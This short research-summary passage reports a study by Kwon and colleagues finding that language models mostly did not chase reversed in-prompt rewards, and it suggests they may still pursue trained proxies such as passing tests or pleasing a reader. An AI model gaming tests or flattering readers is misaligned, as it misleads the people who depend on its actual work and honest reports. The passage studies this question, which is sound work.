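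Further training has not given language models a general drive to raise any number labeled a reward. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested, several of them assistants, mostly kept improving when the rewards in their prompts were reversed. This is evidence against the models pursuing reward itself, but they may still pursue the particular things that earned reward in their own training, such as passing tests or pleasing a reader.
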